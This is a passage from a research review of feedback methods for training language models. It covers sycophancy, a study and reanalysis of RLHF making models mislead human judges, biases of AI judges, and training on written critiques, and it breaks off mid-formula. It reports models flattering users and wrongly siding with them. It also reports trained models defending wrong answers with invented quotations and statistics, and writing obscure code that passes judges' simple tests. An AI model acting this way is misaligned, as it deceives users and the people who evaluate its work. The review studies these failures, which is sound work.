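Evidence that human preferences favour sycophancy dates from at least 2023, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Shapira and colleagues, the study found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. Hosking and colleagues report that it also found that optimizing a model for human preferences can make it more sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness.

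A preference for agreement doesn't always produce a reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues, whose tests on public reward models appeared earlier, work out when it does. They consider a user who holds a false belief, and every possible pairing of an answer that endorses the belief with one that corrects it. If P is the share of judges who prefer the endorsing answer, the quantity that matters under the Bradley–Terry model is

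bias = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

If judges' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and they are biased toward answers that endorse the user's view, those answers get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Light training on that reward will then make the model more sycophantic.

The formula averages log-odds, not votes, so a few lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones. Suppose judges compare one endorsing answer with each of ten corrections. In nine of the comparisons, 60% of judges prefer the endorsing answer. The tenth correction is so clear and tactful that 99% of judges prefer it. The endorsing answer wins nine of the ten comparisons and 54% of all the votes. But each narrow win adds only 0.4 to the total, while the one heavy defeat subtracts 4.6. The bias, which is the average over the ten comparisons, is therefore about −0.1, and corrections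 earn the higher average reward.

As training gets heavier, its result depends less on average rewards and more on the highest ones. In this example, heavier training still favours the truth because the highest-scoring answer is a correction. If that answer had been flattery, heavy training could have increased sycophancy even though corrections scored higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might favour answers that agree with the user. A judge may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake and take agreement as a sign of accuracy. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers than when someone else does. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture. If it is right, who judges the answers could matter as much as the format of their feedback.

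Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. For each prompt in which the user is wrong, the developer lowers the reward of every endorsing answer just enough to keep such answers as common as they were before training. Those answers are hard to recognise, because a reply can endorse a belief without stating it, by choosing which facts to mention. Training may then reinforce whatever kinds of endorsement the developer fails to detect. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage agreement with true beliefs. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it.

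### How people rate a reply that says they were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models telling people that they behaved well, a kind of sycophancy that has no simple factual test. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

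Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four such conflicts and read one reply. Some read GPT-4o's own verdict that they weren't in the wrong. Others read a reply that GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style to reach the forum's verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

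In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants in one of the imagined-conflict experiments and in the live chats rated the quality of the AI's replies from 1 to 7. In both experiments, the average rating was 9% higher, or about half a point, when the AI took their side. Participants also trusted that AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Some called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair", about as often as others said this of the critical one. The replies that people liked better also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

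In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with one they had instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the conflict. Unsurprisingly, people preferred the chatbot that defended them to the one that condemned them. The experiment doesn't show that they would prefer the sycophantic model to one that considered both sides. The researchers also didn't train a model on these ratings, so the effect on training is a plausible inference.

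Another large experiment, however, found that people didn't prefer more sycophantic versions of an AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences, some with objective answers and others moral or subjective. The AI flattered participants and offered more considerations in favour of what they already leaned towards. Yet its advice moved them away from their initial leanings on average, because the information in it generally outweighed the flattery.

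The two studies differ in what was at stake. Someone told that they treated a friend badly has a reason to dislike the reply, unlike someone choosing between two economic options. Schwardmann also varied the degree of sycophancy, whereas Cheng and colleagues' live chats compared approval with condemnation. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The conflicting results make it risky to assume that people always reward flattery, and developers measuring the problem should probably look first at questions about the user's own conduct.

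### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

None of these studies followed the process from judgment through training and back to human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to do that in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether a model would become misleading when its developers didn't intend it to, whereas earlier experiments had often told or trained a model to deceive.

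The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was right. In the reading task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the programming task, a model of similar size, Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote solutions to algorithm problems.

The researchers trained the models on three reward signals. For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgments of single answers and their arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule predicted people's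 verdicts nearly as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups stated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated the false approval rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

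| Reward used in training | Change in overall approval | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of single answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the false approval rate rose by 24.1 points on reading with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming. Each reading question had two options, so a judge who guessed would have accepted about half of the wrong answers. People judging the trained model's wrong answers did worse than that. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard.

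Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then drifted into arguing for the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that people found persuasive. The programming model, after training, wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. People couldn't follow it, so they relied on their own simple tests, and some programs passed all of those despite failing most of the official ones.

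When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the trained models were right more often and misled people far less, so the rewards seemed to be the cause of the problem.

### The reanalysis

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this work, but when they ran the code they noticed that the trained reading model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They describe their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference.

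The code gave the reading model only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, although the average passage had about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether this was enough to settle the question, GPT-4o judged the text insufficient for 86–88% of the examples. The reward models received the question, the two options and the reading model's argument, but no passage. The reading model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so training could improve only how the argument sounded.

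The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated about a third of the prompts and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment.

They did correct the reading experiment and rerun it with the Chatbot Arena type of reward, this time giving both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had it give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%, no better than guessing throughout.

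The missing text may not fully explain the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and its reasoning step but cut the passages again, the pattern did not return, although accuracy stayed close to chance. Supplying the passages explains the large gain in accuracy, but the new model or the reasoning step must also have had some effect. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, so the researchers couldn't test these changes one by one.

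Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, to reflect realistic conditions in which people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other aids for assessing an argument. The reply is somewhat convincing as a description of hurried judges, but less so for the model being trained, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the model read the text it was answering questions about.

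The human judgments were real, and nobody has refuted the finding that people who could consult the passage approved more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. The study still shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward contains almost no information about accuracy. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect would be as large as 24 points.

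The corrected experiment included no human judges. Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy and the reward model's scores, neither of which shows whether the model's wrong answers became more convincing to people. A model that is right 72% of the time might still give more convincing wrong answers than before. The false approval rate counts only wrong answers, so it can rise while accuracy improves.

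Chandna and colleagues also agree that, in theory, optimizing for human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback, which they distinguish from the judgments of paid annotators. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a well-known case of a model flattering its users. Chandna and colleagues question how often, and how strongly, the incentive takes effect in standard training.

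### Would another format have helped?

The study by Wen and colleagues provides little evidence about whether the feedback format matters. On the reading task, false approval rose by 24.1 points when the reward model was trained on judgments of single answers and by 23.5 points when it was trained on comparisons. But neither reward model was given the passage, so no feedback format could have enabled it to identify the right answer. The two sets of judgments also came from different people and covered different material. People judged the final outputs in only one format, marking each as correct or incorrect and giving a level of confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether people who give more fine-grained feedback are harder to fool.

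The other studies also offer few comparisons. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated one AI's replies without seeing the alternative. Someone who read both replies side by side might have noticed what the flattering one left out, or might have liked it even more by contrast. Shapira and colleagues' theory, however, covers only comparisons.

Hosking and colleagues come closest to comparing formats, because they had one group give overall ratings and another mark specific errors in the same texts. An overall rating can hide a factual error, but workers who were asked about errors directly still missed most of them in assertive answers. These workers also gave an overall rating afterwards, and their ratings tracked the marked errors more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't looked for errors. So a list of questions can change what judges pay attention to, but judges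 will still miss errors they don't have the time or knowledge to find.

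## Do side-by-side comparisons reward style more than single ratings do?

A judge who sees two answers together may notice that they contradict each other, or only that one sounds more confident. The evaluability hypothesis allows for both, so settling the question requires experiments that vary an answer's style and collect both side-by-side comparisons and single ratings. Such experiments mostly use AI judges.

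### Adding a distractor to the losing answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight language models as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing and mathematics. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

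The judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and rated single answers from 1 to 7. Verdicts flipped in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of ratings, and these rates were almost the same for all three distractors.

A second test used pairs of equally good answers. Each prompt contained a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program confirmed that both answers followed every rule. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting and to ignore length, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

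| AI judge | Flips, comparisons | Flips, ratings | Ties at equal quality, comparisons | Ties at equal quality, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The large judges flipped about as often as the small ones. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that ratings are more robust and recommend them for tasks such as following instructions or judging correctness.

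### Robust, or just coarse?

A low flip rate doesn't prove that ratings follow quality more closely. A judge who gave every answer a 5 would never flip.

Suppose a judge's impression of an answer can take any value, but the judge must round it to a whole number when giving a rating. A correct answer makes an impression of 5.3 and a wrong one 5.1. Rewriting the wrong answer to sound confident raises it to 5.4. In a side-by-side comparison, the judge picks the correct answer before the rewrite and the wrong one after it. In single ratings, both answers get a 5 before and after, so the rewrite has no effect, but the ratings never favoured the correct answer either.

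Rounding probably affected the experiment's results. Tripathi and colleagues describe weighting each possible score by its probability, which would rarely give two answers exactly the same score. But tie rates were around 90%, which suggests that they compared whole numbers.

But rounding can't explain everything. It never reverses the order of two impressions, so it can turn a wrong verdict into a tie but not into a right one. If a judge rates the better answer higher but prefers the worse one in a side-by-side comparison, it must be giving style less weight when it sees one answer alone.

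A third test also found that style affected comparisons more than ratings. One answer followed all three formatting rules, and the other broke one, two or three of them. Without a distractor, the two large judges could usually identify the better answer whether they were comparing or rating, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of ratings hardly changed. Tied ratings didn't count as correct, so a coarse rating scale can't explain the result.

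This is better evidence for ratings than the difference between 35% and 9%, but the task is unusually favourable to them. The prompt lists the formatting rules, so a judge can check a single answer against each one. Someone rating an explanation of the seasons has no such list. Tripathi and colleagues tested only instruction-following on these prompts and left factual accuracy to future work.

They also ranked six models on MT-Bench and then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons but less in the one based on ratings. However, the three lowest-ranked models under ratings included GPT-4 but not Alpaca-13B, a much weaker early open model. The ranking based on ratings was therefore more stable but may not have been more accurate.

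### What ratings miss when style is equal

Tripathi and colleagues' equal-quality test varied style and held substance constant. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite. The researchers wrote 403 long conversations in which a user reveals preferences, some of which later change. In one, the user insists on a fully online degree, then gets a more regular work schedule and says a hybrid course is fine. One answer uses the new preference, and the other still excludes everything that isn't fully online. The researchers kept the two answers similar in style, completeness and factual correctness.

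Five AI judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it used the conversation, and also compared the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. When comparing, the judges picked the better answer 89.0% of the time. With ratings, the better answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so the worse answer scored higher in only about 1%. Half of the pairs tied for one group of errors, which included relying on outdated preferences.

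The judges also picked the same answer in both orders for 90.5% of pairs. For the other 9.5%, they were right in one order and wrong in the other. These figures are enough to calculate the effect of counting a comparison only when both orders agreed.

| Method | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 63.0% | 35.9% | 1.1% |
| Comparisons, average of both orders | 89.0% | – | 11.0% |
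| Comparisons, only if both orders agree | about 84% | 9.5% | about 6% |

The best method depends on how much harm a wrong label does. If each right label adds 1 point, an undecided pair adds 0 and a wrong label subtracts c points, ratings score 63 − 1.1c per hundred pairs and averaged comparisons score 89 − 11c. Ratings score higher when c is above about 2.6, or above about 4 if developers discard the pairs on which the two orders disagree.

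Liu and colleagues caution that the comparisons were easy partly because every wrong answer appeared beside a matched correct one. Judges who label training data often don't get that help, because both answers may contain the same error.

Together, the two studies fit the earlier prediction that comparisons magnify whatever differs between the answers, whether substance or style. Pairs in real training data differ in both, and which differs more probably varies by task.

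### Coarse scales in speech

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found a similar pattern in AI judges of speech quality. They made 80 clips 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could make comparisons favoured the louder clip. Their average preference was 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference and a tie counts as half a win.

Making clips louder or adding silence barely changed their ratings, but it did affect which versions the judges preferred in side-by-side comparisons. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder clips exactly the same ratings as the originals but favoured the louder ones in comparisons, with a preference of 0.591. Another, UniSRM, gave 86% of clips the same rating after a second of silence was added at each end, but nearly always preferred the original in a comparison.

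Both of these judges rate from 1 to 5. A sixth judge, which can give a score of any size, did react to the changes. It gave lower scores to clips that were made quieter or had silence added, but it didn't give higher scores to louder ones. So at least some of the apparent robustness of ratings comes from scales too coarse to register a small change.

### Distractors that move ratings too

Other distractors, such as a speaker's emotion, affect both formats. Huo and colleagues used recordings of the same speakers reading the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. Emotion significantly changed the scores from four of the five judges that gave ratings, as well as many comparisons.

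*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, by Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), tested three models as judges of jokes, chatbot answers and summaries. The models return choices and scores directly instead of writing text. In one test, a label gave invented figures for previous readers' preferences, with 80% preferring one text and 20% the other. Swapping the figures changed the choice of one judge, Perplexity Decider, in 40.4% of joke pairs. On every task, all three judges also gave higher ratings when reader feedback was favourable than when it was unfavourable, by 3% to 21% of the length of the scale.

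Authorship labels had a more one-sided effect, mostly on comparisons. Labeling a text as written by a person rather than an AI raised its chance of winning a comparison by up to 32 percentage points but moved its rating by at most 1.6% of the scale. The two formats used different texts and units, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, some distractors seem to shift ratings much more than others do, and claims about what other readers thought shift them a lot.

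Length also affects ratings. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 AI judgments, most of them ratings from 0 to 5. On three public sets of questions, longer answers to the same question tended to get higher ratings, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.25. Length accounted for 13–17% of the differences between the systems' scores. As in PRISM, some of the longer answers' advantage may be deserved. On questions that specified a length or format, the correlation disappeared.

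### Decisive verdicts with little behind them

A comparison can produce a winner even when the judge has almost no basis for choosing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, and rate every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons disagreed with the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. On one question, the most common verdict came up only 44% of the time. The answers' average ratings differed by just 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

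Yagubyan concludes that comparisons pick a winner even when the differences between answers are weak or non-existent. That may be right, but both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left the ratings little room to show a difference. On about three in ten questions, a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times. That consistency could reflect a real difference that the ratings missed, or a stable preference for one style.

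Ratings were unstable too. A single rating had a margin of error of 1.2 points either way, several times the typical gap between answers.

Comparisons can also contradict one another in a way that ratings can't. In a separate test by Tripathi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the larger Llama-3-70B. A reward model has to give each answer one score, so it can't fit a set of preferences that ranks A over B, B over C and C over A.

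### More agreement, but a bias towards one position

Unstable verdicts on single pairs can still add up to a reliable ranking. Anand measured how well one AI judge can tell systems apart if it judges an unlimited number of questions. The upper limit is

ceiling = V / (V + W)

where V is the variance in quality between systems, averaged over judges, and W is the variance that arises because judges disagree about which systems are better. More questions don't reduce W, because a judge with unusual tastes keeps them however many answers it reads.

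With six current models as judges, the ceiling for ratings ranged from 0.798 to 0.929 across four sets of questions. The ceiling for comparisons was 0.986, but that test was much smaller, with 11 systems and four judges, and its 95% interval (0.934 to 1.000) slightly overlaps the interval for the best set of ratings. Comparisons therefore probably have a higher ceiling than ratings.

Better instructions can also improve ratings. When Anand replaced general rating instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a ten-point scale and supply some reference answers, the ceiling on the same material rose from 0.623 to 0.798. Vague instructions may therefore explain some of the weakness of ratings.

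Like alpha, the ceiling measures agreement, not accuracy, so it stays high if all the judges favor assertive answers. This is a realistic worry because the four judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment flipped at similar rates.

The order of the answers can also affect side-by-side comparisons, which isn't a problem when each answer is rated alone. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the gap was 25 points. The 8.6-point gap is larger than the median improvement in 53 published results based on win rates, which was 7.0 points.

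Whether the bias favours the first or the second text depends on the judge and sometimes on the task. In Agrawal and Mamidi's study, a model called Jev favoured the second text on every task, while Perplexity Decider favoured the first text when comparing jokes but the second when comparing chatbot answers. The wording of the question can matter even more than the order. A third model, Clef Flash, picked the same answer as both the more helpful and the less helpful in 67.7% of pairs.

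### What is known about people

People also miss errors when they compare answers of similar style. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They then planted one to three errors in one answer from each pair, such as a wrong name, number or date, while trying to keep the style the same. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in one answer, which is correct, and nine in the other.

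Three people without specialist knowledge compared every pair. They declared a tie in 18% of cases, and when they chose a winner, they picked the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time. So they chose correctly in about 63% of all cases and preferred the answer with the planted errors in about 19%, even though no one had made the wrong answers more persuasive.

The result shows that comparing two answers doesn't reliably draw people's attention to a factual error, even when the other answer gives the correct fact. Answers of several sentences differ in many ways, so a difference in one fact is easy to miss. These people didn't rate the answers separately, so we can't tell whether they would have caught more errors or fewer that way.

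Findeis and colleagues tested AI judges on the same pairs. GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time when the prompt asked only for the better text, and 78% when a longer prompt had it write its own answer first. Both prompts asked for a comparison, so the 15-point difference came from the instructions alone.

Huo and colleagues had 15 listeners compare some of the speech clips, with ties allowed. The listeners' preference for louder clips was 0.612, slightly stronger than the AI judges' preference. Their preference for clips that expressed the same meaning in more words was only 0.547, too close to 0.5 to rule out chance, while the AI judges averaged 0.707. Results from AI judges can therefore overstate some human biases and understate others.

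None of these human studies varied both the feedback format and the style of the answers. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of answers but had people judge each one separately, while Bansal and colleagues compared formats without changing the style. An experiment that combined the two would use pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong, and make the wrong answer more assertive for half of the judges. It would randomly assign judges to rate or compare, and report wrong verdicts separately from ties. The rating scale would need to be fine enough that judges score the wrong answer lower when it hasn't been made more assertive. Otherwise, ratings could seem resistant to style only because they never separated the answers.

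### Ties, both orders and instructions

Tripathi and colleagues' comparisons already allowed ties and used both orders, so these precautions don't prevent a distractor from flipping verdicts.

A tie option helps only if judges use it. Agrawal and Mamidi gave three models 53 pairs of chatbot answers on which human preferences had balanced out, and the models never chose "no preference". On 49 pairs of summaries that had split human judges, each model chose it once. They chose it more often for jokes, in 10% to 47% of the pairs where most people had found neither text funnier. People seem more willing to call a tie. Huo and colleagues' listeners did so in about a third of their judgments, but they still favoured the louder clips.

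Developers can also treat close comparisons as ties, for instance by discarding a comparison unless the judge strongly favours one answer. Like a coarse scale, this has the drawback of hiding small differences in quality as well as in style.

Showing each pair in both orders cancels out a general preference for the first or second position. This works better than subtracting a fixed amount from the first answer's win rate, because the size of the bias varied widely between systems in Anand's test. But it doesn't remove a preference for style, since a judge who likes confident answers will pick the confident one in both orders. Repeating the comparison may not remove it either. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 11 repeats matches the verdict of 50 repeats 95% of the time, but all 50 may share the same bias.

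Telling some AI judges to ignore a distractor has little effect. Tripathi and colleagues' instructions already warned against judging by length. Huo and colleagues added a similar warning for one speech judge, and its preference for wordier clips fell only from 0.701 to 0.695.

### Adjusting scores for style

Another remedy leaves the judgments alone and corrects for style afterwards. Findeis and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Dubois and colleagues that uses a statistical model to control for length. In a simple version of this idea, the Bradley–Terry formula gets an extra term:

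P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + g · (length of A − length of B))

The analyst estimates the effect of length, g, from many comparisons, then sets the length term to zero and uses only the rewards. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons with B and is 100 words longer, and that an extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning on average. A 70% win rate is equivalent to log-odds of about 0.85. Subtracting the 0.4 for length leaves 0.45, or a win rate of 61%.

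The correction assumes the extra words are worth nothing. If A is longer because it includes a warning that B leaves out, the adjustment takes away credit that A deserves. The method also requires measuring each distractor. Counting words is easy, but measuring unjustified confidence requires someone to know whether the confidence is justified, which was the original difficulty. A model trained on length-adjusted rewards may also learn to rely on another unmeasured feature that judges like.

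More precise prompts avoid part of this problem. Anand's results suggest that a response has little room to win by length when the prompt asks for 100 words. But many questions have no natural answer length, and few users specify one.

### Why a coarse scale may not protect training

These studies all measured judges' verdicts, but none trained a model on them. This especially limits what we can conclude from the high tie rates of ratings, because a reward model learns from averages over many answers.

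Suppose a confident tone raises a judge's impression of an answer by 0.2 points, and impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers. Rounding impressions to whole-number ratings hides the change for 80% of answers and turns it into a full point for the other 20%. The average rating therefore rises by 0.2, as it would without rounding. A reward model trained with squared error can learn this difference, and best-of-n sampling will then choose the confident answer whenever the rewards are otherwise equal.

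Averaging recovers small differences in quality as well as in style, so it doesn't necessarily favour style. Training depends on how large the average effect of style is compared with that of accuracy, which a count of flips or ties doesn't measure. A direct test would train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using the same answers and judges, then measure how much each model rewards a confident tone and how much it rewards being right.

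## What does a model learn from written critiques?

Suppose someone asks a model about the first Moon landing, and it replies: "Apollo 11 was the first mission to land people on the Moon. It touched down on 20 July 1968, in a triumph that hundreds of millions of people watched live. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." A judge who knows the landing was in 1969 writes: "The date in the second sentence is wrong."

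If the judge had compared this answer with a shorter one that gave the right year, the only thing recorded would be that the shorter answer won. That pair alone isn't enough for a reward model to identify whether the judge objected to the date, the length or the word "triumph". A rating of 4 out of 7 would be just as ambiguous. The critique removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't give the right date, so whoever acts on it has to know or find out that it was 1969.

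Critiques are also harder to train on, because the usual loss functions need a preferred response or a numerical score. Researchers have found several ways around this, some using human-written critiques and others using critiques from AI models.

### Imitating a revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues introduced imitation learning from language feedback in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). The method has five steps:

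1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. A language model estimates how well each revision follows the critique, and the best one is kept.
5. Fine-tuning makes the original model more likely to write that revision when it sees only the prompt.

In the Moon example, one revision might change 1968 to 1969, another might change it to 1970, and a third might only polish the last sentence. If the selection works, the model is fine-tuned on the revision with the right year, but not on the critique. It also learns to imitate every other word of that revision, including "triumph", so this method can fix an error while leaving the surrounding style unchanged.

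Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, using human critiques of 5,000 summaries. Human evaluators then compared summaries from several models with human-written ones.

| Source of the summaries | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
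| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |
| The same, plus best-of-64 with a reward model trained on comparisons | 50.8% |

The first four figures have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the small lead of revisions over human summaries could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that critiques work better than comparisons. Even without critiques, best-of-64 with the comparison-trained reward model beat every fine-tuned model, although it had to generate 64 summaries to return one. Combining critiques with comparisons worked best.

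Some of the improvement came just from asking for a revision. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique. This rose to 63.9% with a critique, and to 69.1% when a model also selected the best of five revisions. In a separate test of selection methods, picking the longest revision beat a random pick 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the AI selection. Evaluators therefore liked the revisions picked by a rule that ignored the critique at least as much as those the AI selected, though the longer summaries may have been better, since most critiques were about missing content.

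### Learning from human critics and editors

In the Reddit experiment, a language model had to work out how to apply each critique. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people write critiques and edit answers to follow them, so that models could learn to do both from human examples. More than 7,000 people took part in this NVIDIA project, with three to five critics for each task. Each critique was 2 to 10 sentences long and opened with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", so it combined a rating with reasons. Other people then edited some of the answers. The training data contain critiques of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

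Wang and colleagues trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers. For the Moon answer, a human editor would change 1968 to 1969, and the edit model would learn from the original, the critique and the corrected version. Comparing the original with the edited answer would also be unusually informative, because only the date differs.

The project did use comparisons of edits. After being trained to imitate human editors, the edit model still returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique named clear faults. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to score good edits above bad or missing ones, and used it to train the edit model with reinforcement learning. The edit model then stopped returning unchanged answers.

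They tested the system on the NVIDIA model that had scored 85.0 on Arena Hard after training on ratings and comparisons. One round of machine critiques and edits raised its score to 87.0, a gain within the margin of error. The score of a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

To isolate the effect of the critiques, the researchers trained another edit model on the same edits but left the critiques out. Before reinforcement learning, this model scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, which has difficult prompts, while the model trained with critiques scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without critiques did better, by 67.4 to 64.4. Critiques therefore seem to help mainly when an answer's faults are hard to find.

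AI judges decided these scores. In a small human evaluation, people compared answers from the original NVIDIA model with answers from a larger version of the system, which generated several answers and many critiques, then kept the best result. On the 44 usable prompts, they preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the larger system's final answers. This raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8, even though it used no critiques or edits when answering.

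### Rewarding an AI judge for finding the right fault

Critiques can also improve the reward itself. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), reward models were given a machine-written critique of an answer before scoring it. Critiques from larger models improved the reward models' accuracy more than those from smaller ones. In an early test, a small set of human critiques worked slightly better than critiques from GPT-4-Turbo.

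Some newer reward models are AI judges that write their own critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually reward the judge only for choosing the right answer, which it can do half the time by guessing. In the Moon example, a judge that rejects the answer for giving the wrong year gets the same reward as one that rejects it for being too long.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often AI judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each judge's critique made the same main points as a human critique from HelpSteer3. Among correct verdicts, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own critiques failed this check, as did 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Some of the critiques that failed may have been valid for reasons the human critic didn't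 mention.

The researchers then added a bonus to the reward for a correct verdict if the accompanying critique matched the human one. A second model learned to predict the bonus for pairs without human critiques. On seven tests of judging, the scores of the resulting AI judge average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its listed scores.)

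The bonus also changed the AI judge's critiques, which used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the judge rewarded only for verdicts relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Wang and colleagues also trained a language model with each judge. Four other AI judges preferred the answers of the model trained with the bonus-rewarded judge by 52.3% to 39.4%, with the rest tied, even though its answers were shorter.

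Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn each human critique into a short checklist of points that a good critique should make. One model learns to write such checklists for new pairs of answers, and another marks whether the AI judge's critique covers each point. If the critique gets m points right, leaves out u and misstates e, its score is

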